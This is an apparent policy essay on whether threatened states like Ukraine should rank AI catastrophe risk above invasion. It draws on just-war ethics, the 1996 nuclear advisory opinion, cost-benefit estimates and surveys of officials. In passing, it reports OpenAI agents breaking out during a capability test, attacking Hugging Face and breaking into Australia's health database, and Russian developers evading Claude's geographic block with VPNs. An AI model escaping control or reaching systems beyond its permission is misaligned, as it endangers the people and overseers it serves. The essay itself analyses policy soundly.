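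Limits on use suit weapons better. A rule could give a recognition program wide freedom to chase an unmanned drone over an empty field, but require a human decision before the same program struck a vehicle with people inside. Such a rule would do little about loss of control, because a model can be dangerous before anyone uses it. OpenAI's agents broke out during a test of their abilities, when no customer was using them.

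The two kinds of limit therefore have to work together, and the limit on size has to apply to armies as well. It is reasonable to exempt small military systems from it, since they are not the ones that might escape everyone's control. Exempting military models of any size would mainly benefit the United States and China, which are most able to train the largest ones. Ukraine trains no frontier models, so it would give up very little by accepting a size limit that covers armies. The United States and China would have to let someone check their military data centres. Grantland and colleagues report that in February 2026 neither would even sign a summit declaration on military AI that 35 of the 85 countries present supported.

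## Whether a threat must be civilizational to take priority

An exemption for small military systems would remove much of a threatened state's trade-off between the two dangers, but its government would still have limited money, officials and diplomatic favours, so it might have to accept more of one danger to reduce the other. People who argue about whether a danger must threaten all of humanity to take priority often confuse three questions: which danger is worse, which one a government has the strongest duty to prevent, and which one it can do the most about.

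A smaller threat can rightly take priority over a larger one. A surgeon may believe that antibiotic-resistant bacteria will kill far more people than appendicitis and still be right to spend the evening removing an appendix. The patient is the surgeon's responsibility and the operation will probably help, whereas one surgeon can do very little about resistant bacteria.

Human extinction would be worse than the conquest of one country, even counting only the harm to that country's own people, because they would die with everyone else. But the size of each danger also depends on how likely it is. If extinction is unlikely enough, a likely conquest can still be the bigger danger to a citizen. A vulnerable country may also suffer more than others from an AI disaster that falls short of extinction.

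### Supreme emergency

The ethics of war offers the best-known treatment of a government's duty when its country may not survive. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that a country normally may not deliberately kill civilians to avoid defeat, but he made an exception for what Winston Churchill had called a "supreme emergency". The danger must be both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind.

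Governments at war tend to consider how close a danger is rather than what kind of danger it is. Stanley Baldwin, then a senior British minister, argued in 1932 that a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has, whatever he has promised. Walzer objected that a government can have its back to the wall when it stands to lose only a province or some money, and that such losses do not justify a massacre.

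Walzer called Nazism "an ultimate threat to everything decent in our lives", and from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942 a Nazi victory also seemed close. Bombers were then Britain's only means of attacking Germany, and they could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. A 1941 study found that only a third of the planes that attacked their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it. Walzer thought that British leaders could justify bombing cities in those two years, committing a definite crime for a chance of preventing an immeasurable evil. But by July 1942 Churchill recognized that Russia and the United States had opened other ways to win. The bombing continued until 1945 and killed about 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians. The great majority of those civilians died after the emergency had passed, and Walzer found no moral justification for their deaths.

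Nazism threatened much of the world, so this example leaves open whether a danger to one country is enough. Walzer imagined a similar threat to Britain alone and decided it would still be a supreme emergency, "though not without hesitation and worry". He argued that leaders may sacrifice themselves, but not their countrymen, to uphold the moral law.

Walzer hesitated because most people think that a man may not kill an innocent bystander to save his own life, and it is hard to explain why a nation may do so to save itself. He considered the answer that a nation contains more people, but doubted it because large nations would then have greater rights than small ones. He relied instead on the value of political communities, whose members share a way of life and pass it on to their children. In his view, people can live in a world where murders sometimes happen, but a world where whole peoples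 are enslaved or massacred is unbearable.

If Walzer is right, a danger does not have to be civilizational to give a government extraordinary rights. This partly supports people who put national survival first. Ukraine's danger is certainly close, but whether it is horrifying enough depends on what a Russian victory would bring. Walzer is unclear about whether losing independence is enough. He lists it only as one of the possible results of defeat, but he also counts the freedom of political communities among the highest values of international society. Other philosophers who accept the idea of a supreme emergency would count the extermination of a people, but not the loss of independence alone.

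AI presents the opposite difficulty. No danger is more horrifying than extinction, but experts disagree about whether AI is close to causing it.

Walzer set a lower bar for going to war, which he thought Israel met in June 1967. Egypt had expelled UN troops from the Sinai, built up its army there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and its president had announced that Egypt's goal in any war would be to destroy Israel. Walzer thought a state could strike first if its enemy clearly intended to harm it and was actively preparing to, and if waiting would greatly increase the risk. AI companies do not intend to harm anyone, so the case for AI caution rests mainly on the risk of waiting. By Walzer's standard, that risk would not justify bombing a rival's data centres, which is the last resort in the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues. Pacing needs much less justification because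 it is not an act of war.

### Primoratz's criticism

The philosopher Igor Primoratz thinks Walzer makes it too easy for governments to justify killing civilians. In *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* (2011), he agrees that some catastrophes would be terrible enough to override the protection of civilians. But he finds Walzer's test vague and proposes a more specific and much stricter one, which he calls "moral disaster". Under it, deliberately killing civilians is almost absolutely wrong. In an article for LSE (2013), he raises the same objection to using Walzer's standard to defend terrorism.

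Primoratz is right that the phrase "survival and freedom" is vague. A threat to a community's survival and freedom could mean genocide or a puppet government that lasts a few years. A state that wanted to escape an AI safety rule could easily describe its situation in those words.

Primoratz also rejects a more forgiving view held by Brian Orend, another of Walzer's critics. Orend thinks that a nation in a supreme emergency acts like a terrified animal, so what it does is wrong but excusable. Primoratz replies that governments decide such matters in committees, with time to weigh the alternatives. This is even more true of AI policy, where a ministry that spends months writing rules for autonomous weapons cannot claim it acted in panic. Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, goes further than Primoratz and allows no exception, because he thinks leaders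 always have a morally better alternative, and often a strategically better one.

Both sides in a war can also claim an emergency. Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, considers whether an enemy could also use Walzer's argument. Russia's leaders have described the war in Ukraine as a fight for their country's existence. *Even Dirtier Hands in War* lists being the victim of aggression among Walzer's conditions, which would rule Russia out, but few governments admit to being the aggressor. If an AI agreement let members suspend their duties in an emergency, someone other than the member claiming the emergency would therefore need to decide when there was one. The agreement would also need a way to end the suspension, or governments might keep it long after the danger had passed, as Britain did with its bombing of cities.

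### The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons

Judges have faced a similar question about the survival of one state and of everyone. In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The court answered with an advisory opinion, which, unlike a judgment, does not bind states.

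The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) holds that using these weapons would generally violate the laws of war, which forbid weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. But the judges also recognized every state's fundamental right to survival, and said they could not decide whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence, when its "very survival" was at stake. They split seven to seven on this part, which passed on President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote.

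The seven who voted against it did so for conflicting reasons. Gilbert Guillaume thought the law could not take nuclear weapons away from a state that had no other means of surviving. Abdul Koroma and Christopher Weeramantry thought using them would always be unlawful. Koroma feared that the opinion let the states most likely to use them judge their own case. Weeramantry said a rule permitting their use was fit for a suicide club, and argued that no credible legal system could permit an act that might destroy the civilization that system belonged to.

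Carl-August Fleischhauer, who voted with Bedjaoui, tried to reconcile self-defence with the laws of war by giving them equal rank. He concluded that nuclear weapons could be a lawful last resort for a state whose existence was in danger, though only in an extremely narrow range of cases.

Mohamed Shahabuddeen, another dissenter, asked most directly what should give way if a state could not defend itself without endangering the human species. "A world without people is a world without States," he wrote in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* (1996). He meant that a state has rights only while other states exist to hold them against, so the law cannot consistently give it a right to do something that would end them all. This argument is strong against a right to destroy humanity but much weaker against a right to add slightly to an existing risk, which is the most that a country like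 Ukraine is likely to do with AI.

Bedjaoui did not want anyone to take his vote as permission to use nuclear weapons. In *Declaration of President Bedjaoui* (1996), he described a conflict between two fundamental principles, neither of which could be reduced to the other. But because the use of nuclear weapons tends to escalate, he thought it "quite foolhardy" to put one state's survival above mankind's without hesitation.

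The judges were worried about a means of defence that could itself kill everyone, which an interceptor drone could not do. A closer parallel would be a threatened state, or its protector, rushing to train a poorly controlled frontier model because it expected to lose a war without one. The opinion neither clearly permits this nor contains a clear prohibition that other countries could invoke.

The judges disagreed about whether a desperate state may use the bomb, but they all agreed that states must negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament and bring the talks to a conclusion. A threatened state could likewise keep the weapons it needs while working for a treaty on frontier AI, though no treaty yet obliges it to.

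### Partiality and its limits

In philosophy, **partiality** means giving extra weight to the interests of people to whom one is specially connected. Most people expect it of a government. Ukrainians pay taxes to their state, obey its laws and can be drafted into its army, and in return the state owes them protection that it does not owe Brazilians. Walzer's point about a shared way of life gives another reason for partiality, since nobody else can preserve Ukraine if Ukrainians do not.

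Governments also have a practical reason to put their own citizens first, since the world's people are probably safer if some two hundred governments each look after their own than if every government tries to look after everyone. But this division of labour fails when a danger crosses every border and no government can deal with it alone. Loss of control of AI is such a danger, so the same reasoning gives each government a reason to help deal with it.

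None of these arguments establishes how much extra weight a government can reasonably give its own citizens. Foreigners outnumber Ukrainians by more than 200 to one, so if Ukraine's government valued each Ukrainian as much as 200 foreigners, the rest of humanity would still have slightly more weight in total. Judging by their budgets, most governments seem to use a far higher ratio, at least when deciding whom to help.

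Endangering people is different from failing to help them. A father may buy medicine for his own child before helping a stranger's child, but he may not take the other child's medicine. In the same way, a government may spend money on air defence even when the same money could save more lives abroad, but it may not protect its own people by putting foreigners at serious risk.

Walzer's example is Norway. In the first winter of the Second World War, Germany was shipping Swedish iron ore through the waters of neutral Norway. Churchill wanted to mine those waters and argued that Britain was fighting for small nations everywhere, Norway included. Britain laid the mines on 8 April 1940. Germany, whose agents had followed the months of planning, invaded the next day and occupied the country. Walzer thought Britain's cause was just but condemned its plan. Britain was not yet close to defeat and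 was hoping for a quick victory. He argued that a just cause does not entitle a country to reduce its own risk at the expense of innocent people, and that the Norwegians had a right to judge the German threat for themselves.

This gives Ukraine considerable freedom with interceptors, because their failures would mostly harm Ukrainians and Russian forces. It would have much less freedom to shelter a company from safety rules on frontier models in return for military help, because people everywhere would then bear a risk they had not accepted. The same objection applies more strongly to the United States and China, whose companies already expose Ukrainians to whatever danger frontier AI creates.

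In *The supreme emergency of war*, Neu argues that Walzer was wrong to confine the moral problem to intentional killing, because leaders already face it when they know that their actions will kill innocent people. On this view, developers and governments cannot dismiss the problem just by saying that they do not intend to harm anybody. AI is still further from intentional killing, since nobody knows that a frontier model will kill anyone. People also impose small risks on strangers in ordinary life, for example by driving, so a threatened state can defend an AI policy that adds very little to the danger to others. As the added danger grows, the state's need has to be more desperate and its alternatives fewer.

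### What people alive today should be willing to pay

A government that gave no weight to foreigners or future generations would still have a reason to prevent global catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley (2024) support this claim in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* with cost-benefit analysis, which American officials use to evaluate rules on road safety and pollution. They object to basing public policy on the argument from scale because it could require extreme sacrifices from people alive now for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept.

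In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Relying mostly on Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, they put the risk at 10 per cent from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent from nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each person's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five in nine. An average American has roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying this way within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

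Shulman and Thornley consider a programme that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

1. The programme lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 of the country's 330 million people on average.
2. Officials value a life by what people will pay to reduce small risks, for instance by how much extra pay they want for a dangerous job. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the range used by the Department of Transportation, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
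3. The benefit comes later than the cost, so they discount it by 7 per cent a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion.
4. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would belong to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth about $517 billion, which is still more than the programme costs.

These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefit more than five times the cost. With a more usual value for a life and a lower discount rate, it would be over twenty times the cost.

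The result depends heavily on how much the programme reduces risk, but they have no measurements of this. They ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours, and make the modest guess that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. On the cautious assumptions, the programme would not be worth its cost if it reduced the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

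The items in the calculation add up to about $320 billion, nearly all of it for protection against pandemics. At most $10 billion is for work on AI safety and governance. The calculation therefore supports paying for research into controlling AI, but it has little bearing on whether to slow AI down, because a slowdown would also mean that people got some medicines, income and weapons later or never.

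A smaller and poorer country would gain much less from the same reduction. If it had a tenth of America's population and valued a life at a tenth of the American figure, its gain would be about $6.5 billion rather than $646 billion, too little to justify paying for the programme alone. Shulman and Thornley make a similar point about the United States. A $1 trillion measure that lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for America alone on their cautious figures, but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the bill.

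Lee's *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* makes a much simpler comparison. The United States spends about $800 billion a year on its military, roughly 8,000 times what Lee counts as spending on AI safety. Lee concludes that American policymakers must either spend far more on AI safety or believe that the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller. Commenters objected that a government should compare how much good extra spending would do, because a large risk that money cannot reduce does not justify a large budget. Lee replied that nobody knows that AI risk cannot be reduced, and that a fair chance of reducing it is reason enough to spend. This is a good reply for the United States, where the leading developers are, but it is much less convincing for a country with hardly any influence over them.

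### A worked comparison of risk and influence

Invented numbers can show how much that influence matters. Suppose that over the next decade a country has a 40 per cent chance of an invasion that would kill 2 per cent of its people, and a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone. AI is then the greater danger to an average citizen's life, with a 1 per cent chance of killing them, compared with 0.8 per cent for the invasion.

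But suppose the state can reduce the danger from invasion by a quarter, and the danger from AI by only a thousandth. Better defences would lower the citizen's risk of death by 0.2 percentage points, while work on AI would lower it by 0.001 points. Defence would reduce the risk 200 times as much, even though invasion is the smaller danger, so a government that wanted to keep its people alive should put defence first.

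The table varies the risk from AI and the share of influence. The chip supplier is a country in a position like Taiwan's, and the quarter share is also an invented figure. The comparison in every case is with the 0.2-point gain from better defences.

| Who acts on AI | Share of the influence needed | Cut in a citizen's risk if the AI risk is 1% | Cut in a citizen's risk if the AI risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
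| The state alone | One thousandth | 0.001 points | 0.01 points |
| A coalition | One tenth | 0.1 points | 1 point |
| A state that holds a key part of the chip supply | One quarter | 0.25 points | 2.5 points |

For a state acting alone, raising the AI risk from 1 to 10 per cent does not change the ranking, because defence still saves 20 times more of its people than AI caution does. No estimate of AI risk would reverse the result, since a thousandth of even a 100 per cent risk is only 0.1 percentage points. (If the catastrophe were certain, surviving an invasion would also be worth less, since the survivors would not live long.) Arguing about the probability of doom therefore does not address the main obstacle to persuading a small country, which is how little it can reduce the risk alone.

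For a coalition with a tenth of the influence, the choice between working on AI and improving defences depends on the estimated AI risk. If the risk is 1 per cent, working on AI does half as much for each citizen as improving defences. At 2 per cent the two do equally well, and at 10 per cent working on AI does much more.

However, a government deciding whether to join should not automatically credit itself with the coalition's whole result. Its decision is worth the full tenth if the other members would give up without it, but only the state's own thousandth if the coalition would do equally well without it. Real agreements may also do nothing until enough countries have joined and then do a great deal, whereas the table assumes that every bit of influence helps equally.

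The chip supplier should put AI first even at a 1 per cent AI risk, though the margin is narrow. But withholding chips might increase the danger from invasion by making its neighbour more likely to attack or its allies less willing to help. At that level of AI risk, the 0.25-point gain would disappear if the chance of invasion rose by 12.5 percentage points, from 40 to 52.5 per cent. A smaller increase would be enough to make defence the better priority again.

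So far the comparison counts only deaths, which leaves out much of what Ukrainians are fighting for. Suppose the citizens consider the possible loss of their state so bad that an invasion is, on average, equivalent to the death of 10 per cent of them instead of 2 per cent. Better defences are then worth 1 point instead of 0.2. For the chip supplier, defence is now far ahead if the AI risk is 1 per cent, and about equal to the coalition's work if the risk is 10 per cent. An AI catastrophe would end the state too, but that adds proportionately little to the harm of everyone dying. The ranking can therefore depend on how much people value self-rule, and a government cannot work out from statistics how much that should be.

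Counting foreigners has the opposite effect. If the country has 40 million people, about a two-hundredth of the world's population, lowering everyone's risk by 0.001 percentage points saves as many lives as lowering its own people's risk by 0.2 points. If the state valued all lives equally, even acting alone it would have almost no reason to prefer defence, as long as only deaths count and the AI risk is 1 per cent. At 10 per cent, AI would be ten times as important. Favouring its own citizens reverses this, which is why a government and an impartial philosopher can accept the same figures and rank the dangers differently.

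Costs can also reverse the ranking. Better defences would save 80,000 of the country's 40 million people on average, and its work on AI would save 400. If the defences cost $80 billion, that is $1 million per life saved. If the work on AI took only a few diplomats and technical experts and cost $4 million, that would be $10,000 per life saved. The government should then pay for the experts before it buys the last few interceptors, even though it would still spend far more on defence.

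## How governments, experts and publics rank AI against other dangers

Several of the governments closest to Russia asked for mandatory testing of frontier AI in September 2026, so the danger of invasion had not crowded out every other concern. But the evidence on how threatened states rank AI against invasion is thin, because the request required little of those governments and most surveys of experts and the public do not have people compare AI with an attack on their own country.

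### Leaders at the United Nations

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's main debate that month, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, only five delegations had raised it. These counts don't show how governments ranked AI against other dangers, because they include every mention of AI, whatever the speaker's view. Fair access to AI was one of the main themes, and a president who wanted more AI is counted the same way as one who feared it, or as Zelensky, who wanted the world to slow down weapons.

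The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, came closer to ranking the dangers. Days before the session, he named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as "three existential threats" but left out war. He used "existential" loosely, since inequality will not end humanity. He spoke for an organization of nearly all the world's countries, so he had reason to stress dangers that they share. Aguirre recounts that Guterres used his farewell address to the leaders to ask for "responsible pacing" of AI and to warn against killer robots.

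On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France, which held the presidency, argued that AI makes dangerous knowledge about computer networks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would make it a matter of international security. This argument about misuse is easier to make to the Council than one about loss of control, because the Council already deals with terrorists and banned weapons. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked the members for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

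Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, replied that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position. The week's most prominent objection to international control came from the United States, which is not a threatened state.

### Who signed the call for control

The declaration led by Finland and Norway is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched it on 21 September, and the Dutch government published it the next day. Aguirre counted 22 signatory countries, and Stanciuc counted 21 plus the European Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The original list, however, has 22 leaders from 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both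 signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Stubb's office confirms this count in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026).

The 20 countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Their leaders made three requests:

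1. Companies should test models before release and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organizations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

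The table compares the original signatories with other countries in similar situations.

| Situation | Signed | Not on the original list |
|---|---|---|
| Under Russian attack, or with Russian troops on its territory | Moldova | Ukraine |
| NATO members with a land border with Russia | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Norway | Lithuania, Poland |
| Hostile neighbours in the Middle East or Asia | Bahrain, United Arab Emirates | India, Israel, Pakistan, South Korea, Taiwan |
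| G7, the group of large rich democracies | Canada, Germany | France, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom, United States |

Four of the six NATO members that share a land border with Russia signed, compared with seven of the other 26. If fear of Russia made governments neglect AI, one would expect the opposite. But the numbers are small, and Finland and Norway wrote the text. Only two of the other four neighbours signed. None of the threatened South or East Asian states in the table took part.

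Not signing the declaration is poor evidence that a government does not care about AI risk. Taiwan is not a member of the UN, and the declaration asked UN members to act. France did not sign, but President Emmanuel Macron pressed for stronger controls on AI that same week. Britain did not sign either, but Stanciuc reports that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20. South Korea's president had chaired a Council debate on AI a year earlier. Some governments may have wanted to avoid annoying Washington, or may not have had time to approve the text.

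The signatures are not much better as evidence of how highly a government ranks AI. The declaration calls for testing and oversight, and does not mention weapons or armed forces. It is not binding, and it neither specifies the capability levels that would call for action nor creates a testing regime, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). It also does not explicitly call for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Estonia could sign it without giving up any drones, and has no frontier AI companies to slow down.

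Signing may have hurt Estonia and Latvia diplomatically, since they rely on American protection and Trump had publicly rejected the calls for a slowdown only eight days before. Their leaders were evidently willing to disagree with him in writing on this subject, which is modest evidence that they take the danger seriously. It does not show what they would do if AI caution threatened their defences.

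Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that AI's risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation. That reason would also apply to a threatened state. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had a more immediate reason. Two days after the launch, he disclosed that the OpenAI agent had broken into his government's health statistics database.

### What agencies write

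Government agencies put more thought into their documents than leaders do into most speeches, but each agency writes about the dangers it is responsible for. The yearly report from Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service deals mainly with Russia because the service's job is to watch hostile states. An AI that escaped from an American company would be someone else's responsibility until it attacked Estonia. If an intelligence report gives such an accident little space, that reflects how the government divides its work more than what its priorities are.

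Britain is safer from invasion than Estonia, and its National Risk Register is meant to compare very different dangers. In 2023 the register listed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing problem rather than a sudden event. It scores sudden events, such as pandemics and attacks on infrastructure, by likelihood and impact, but it did not score chronic risks this way. The register therefore showed that British officials took AI seriously, but not whether they considered it worse than a war. The Estonian and British documents differ largely because they serve different purposes, so comparing them would be a poor test of whether threatened states rank AI lower.

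In an unusually direct comparison, the American defence department stated in its AI strategy of January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026). Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. In a June memorandum, the president told the department to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons and to bring frontier models to soldiers and intelligence analysts faster.

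Ukraine's Defence Ministry still requires a human to verify targets, even in the middle of a war. This does not directly contradict the American sentence, which concerns the speed of adoption and does not call for removing human control. But if danger alone determined how much risk an army would accept from AI, that sentence should have come from Ukraine's ministry rather than from American officials thinking of competition with China.

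### A survey of American security professionals

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed people whose job is to weigh such dangers. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran the survey with support from Aguirre's Future of Life Institute. IST invited 350 people through professional contacts and recommendations, and 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. All were based in the United States, and 87 per cent worked or had worked for its government. The survey closed six days before OpenAI confirmed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the answers do not reflect the alarm that followed.

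The respondents ranked the three greatest threats from AI to American national security:

- 72 per cent included misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons.
- 51 per cent included automated disinformation.
- 39 per cent included security weaknesses in AI systems.
- 39 per cent included people gradually handing over control to AI.

These answers rank AI threats against each other, not against war. They also suggest that comparing AI with war can be misleading, because the threat respondents named most often was an enemy using AI. For Ukraine, a Russian drone that picks its own targets is both an AI risk and part of the invasion, so it would fit both answers in a survey that made Ukrainians choose between "AI" and "Russia".

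The respondents were also seriously worried about control. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, and 87 per cent of them put it at 10 per cent or more. Their answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15 to 75 per cent. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues only paraphrase the question, and some respondents may have been thinking of a single hacking program that its operators could not stop, while others imagined AI that nobody could ever stop.

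The security experts surveyed typically saw a one-in-three chance of losing control of AI, but most put the chance of extinction by AI in the next 50 years below 1 per cent. Someone who gave both answers must believe that at most about one loss of control in 33 would lead to extinction. A newspaper could truthfully report either answer alone, and readers would get very different impressions of how worried the experts are.

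Of the respondents, 26 per cent thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. A 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe of that size is a smaller risk to the average person than a half per cent chance of extinction, though it sounds more alarming. Ten million people are about one in 800 of the world's population, so if the victims could live anywhere, an average person would have a one-in-8,000 chance of dying in the catastrophe. A half per cent chance of extinction would give everyone a one-in-200 chance of death, which is 40 times as high.

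### How much risk the respondents would accept

IST also asked how much risk of an AI catastrophe society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The largest group, 35 per cent, would accept less than 1 per cent. Another 26 per cent would accept 5 per cent or more, including 12 per cent who would accept 20 per cent or more, and 24 per cent were too uncertain to give a limit. Some people's limits were therefore at least 20 times higher than those of others with similar jobs in the same country. Officials in a threatened state could likewise accept a different level of risk from American officials, even if both groups knew the same amount about AI and thought a catastrophe equally likely.

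In the survey, 56 people gave usable answers about both the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they would accept, and 61 per cent of them put the risk at or above that level. The risk was in a higher range than their limit for 45 per cent, in the same range for 16 per cent and in a lower range for 39 per cent. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say in one heading that most experts place the risk above their limit, but only 25 of the 56 did. The finding is still worrying because most of these people come from a government that is trying to speed up AI.

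Thirty-eight per cent of them favoured a balance between speed and safety, while 32 per cent leaned towards safety and 29 per cent towards speed. In a foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, describe the balance as tilted towards caution, though those leaning towards safety outnumbered those leaning towards speed by about three people out of 111.

Respondents agreed more on particular limits. Almost all of them, 96 per cent, thought that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 56 per cent wanted to rule out lethal autonomous weapons that act without human authorization. One respondent called for the United States to support a ban on such weapons when they target people, pointing out that pilots in Ukraine already use drones to hunt people. Ukraine's officials usually treat the war as a reason to build AI weapons rather than limit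 them.

The respondents supported limits on AI but were not hostile to its military use. Only 2 per cent thought that AI offered the American armed forces no significant opportunities, and 73 per cent saw a major opportunity in defending computer networks. When asked which kind of AI to develop first, 10 per cent chose systems that were both general-purpose and highly autonomous, while 28 per cent chose highly autonomous systems with a narrow purpose, a description that fits an interceptor drone. These answers are close to the compromise of slowing frontier AI while exempting many defensive systems, although the question was about priorities and not about what governments should prohibit.

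The respondents also rated international coordination the least effective of the ways IST listed to reduce catastrophic risk, although 61 per cent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI weapons. They had more faith in testing models and building in technical safeguards. A government could share their doubts about coordination and still sign the Finnish–Norwegian declaration, which calls for testing before it calls for a new institution.

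None of this shows what Ukrainian or Estonian officials think. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues admit, the sample probably contains too many people who already consider AI important, since 93 per cent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Inviting more people from the same networks would not have corrected this bias, although the foreword suggests that the sample's size guarded against it. Even a perfect survey of American officials would not show how an immediate threat to one's own country changes the ranking, which matters most here.

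### Executives and the public

For its Global Risks Report of January 2026, the World Economic Forum, which organizes the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, surveyed more than 1,300 experts and leaders around the world about the severity of different risks. For the next two years, they ranked war between or within states fifth and harmful results of AI 30th. For the next ten years, they ranked AI fifth, and war fell out of the top ten.

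The Forum also asks about 11,000 business executives to choose the five greatest risks to their own country. That survey includes more than 100 countries and would be much better for comparing threatened states with safe ones, but the questions cover only the next two years. Executives in a threatened state could leave AI off their list because they expect it to become dangerous later, even if they consider it the greatest danger of the century. Those who do choose AI may be worried about cheaper competitors. The Forum's AI category covers harm to people, businesses and economies, and does not separate extinction from other harms.

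Surveys of the public usually leave out either AI or countries under threat. In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, asked people in 25 countries whether false information online, the economy, terrorism, climate change and infectious diseases were major threats to their country, but it did not ask about AI. The Munich Security Index, which the Munich Security Conference compiles from opinion surveys, regularly covers the G7 and several large emerging economies, including India, but leaves out Israel, Taiwan, South Korea and the Baltic states.

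In 2025 Pew asked separately whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more excited or more concerned. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. Without a question about both AI and North Korea, nobody can tell how much living next to a nuclear-armed enemy explains the difference. South Koreans may also be more hopeful because their economy depends heavily on making electronics, including the memory chips that AI needs. The question was also only about daily life, and someone who enjoys using a chatbot can still fear that a later system will escape control.

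The World Economic Forum's survey gives the best clue of these surveys to how a threatened state might think, because it separates the near future from the more distant one. A Ukrainian minister who ranked Russia far above AI for the next two years would give much the same answer as experts in peaceful countries, and could still rank AI first for the 2030s. But governments may have to make decisions about AI sooner. IST's respondents gave 2032 as their median date for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field. If they are right, a government that puts off thinking about AI until its war ends could have very little time left.

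## What an AI slowdown would cost a country under threat

Slowing frontier AI could weaken a threatened state's weapons, leave its computer networks worse defended, hold back its economy or make it more dependent on whoever controls the best models. For Ukraine in 2026, the effect on weapons looks small, but the harm to cyber defence could be serious. However, the clearest example of such harm so far came from an American decision about access and had nothing to do with how fast companies were developing AI.

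### Weapons at the front

Most of the battlefield AI that OBOZ.UA listed in its interview with Stupak, such as target recognition and steering without satellite navigation, has to work when signals are jammed, so it relies on small programs inside the drone. A slowdown would not remove those programs or stop Ukrainian engineers from improving them. It poses a greater risk to Ukraine's intelligence and planning work, where frontier and military AI are harder to separate.

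Ukraine's most urgent shortages are also of equipment and the factories to build it, which a better chatbot would not provide. Stupak said that interceptors able to catch jet-powered drones were barely in mass production, and that Ukraine needed more radars to spot the drones in time. Building more interceptors could leave it with far fewer attack drones. He also feared that by the end of 2027 Ukraine's current long-range drones would be much less effective against Russia.

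Frontier models do affect weapons in another way, because engineers use them to write software. Anthropic found that Russian developers had used Claude to write programs for a swarm of attack drones, using virtual private networks to get around the company's geographical block, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI передает Украине секретное оружие на основе ИИ для защиты от кибератак*. If frontier development slowed, engineers on both sides would keep the coding assistants they have and wait longer for better ones. The delay would hurt Ukraine only if the next assistant would have helped its engineers more than Russia's. Nobody has measured this difference, which is probably small over a few months but could matter over several years if Petraeus is right about swarms.

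### The model OpenAI offered Ukraine

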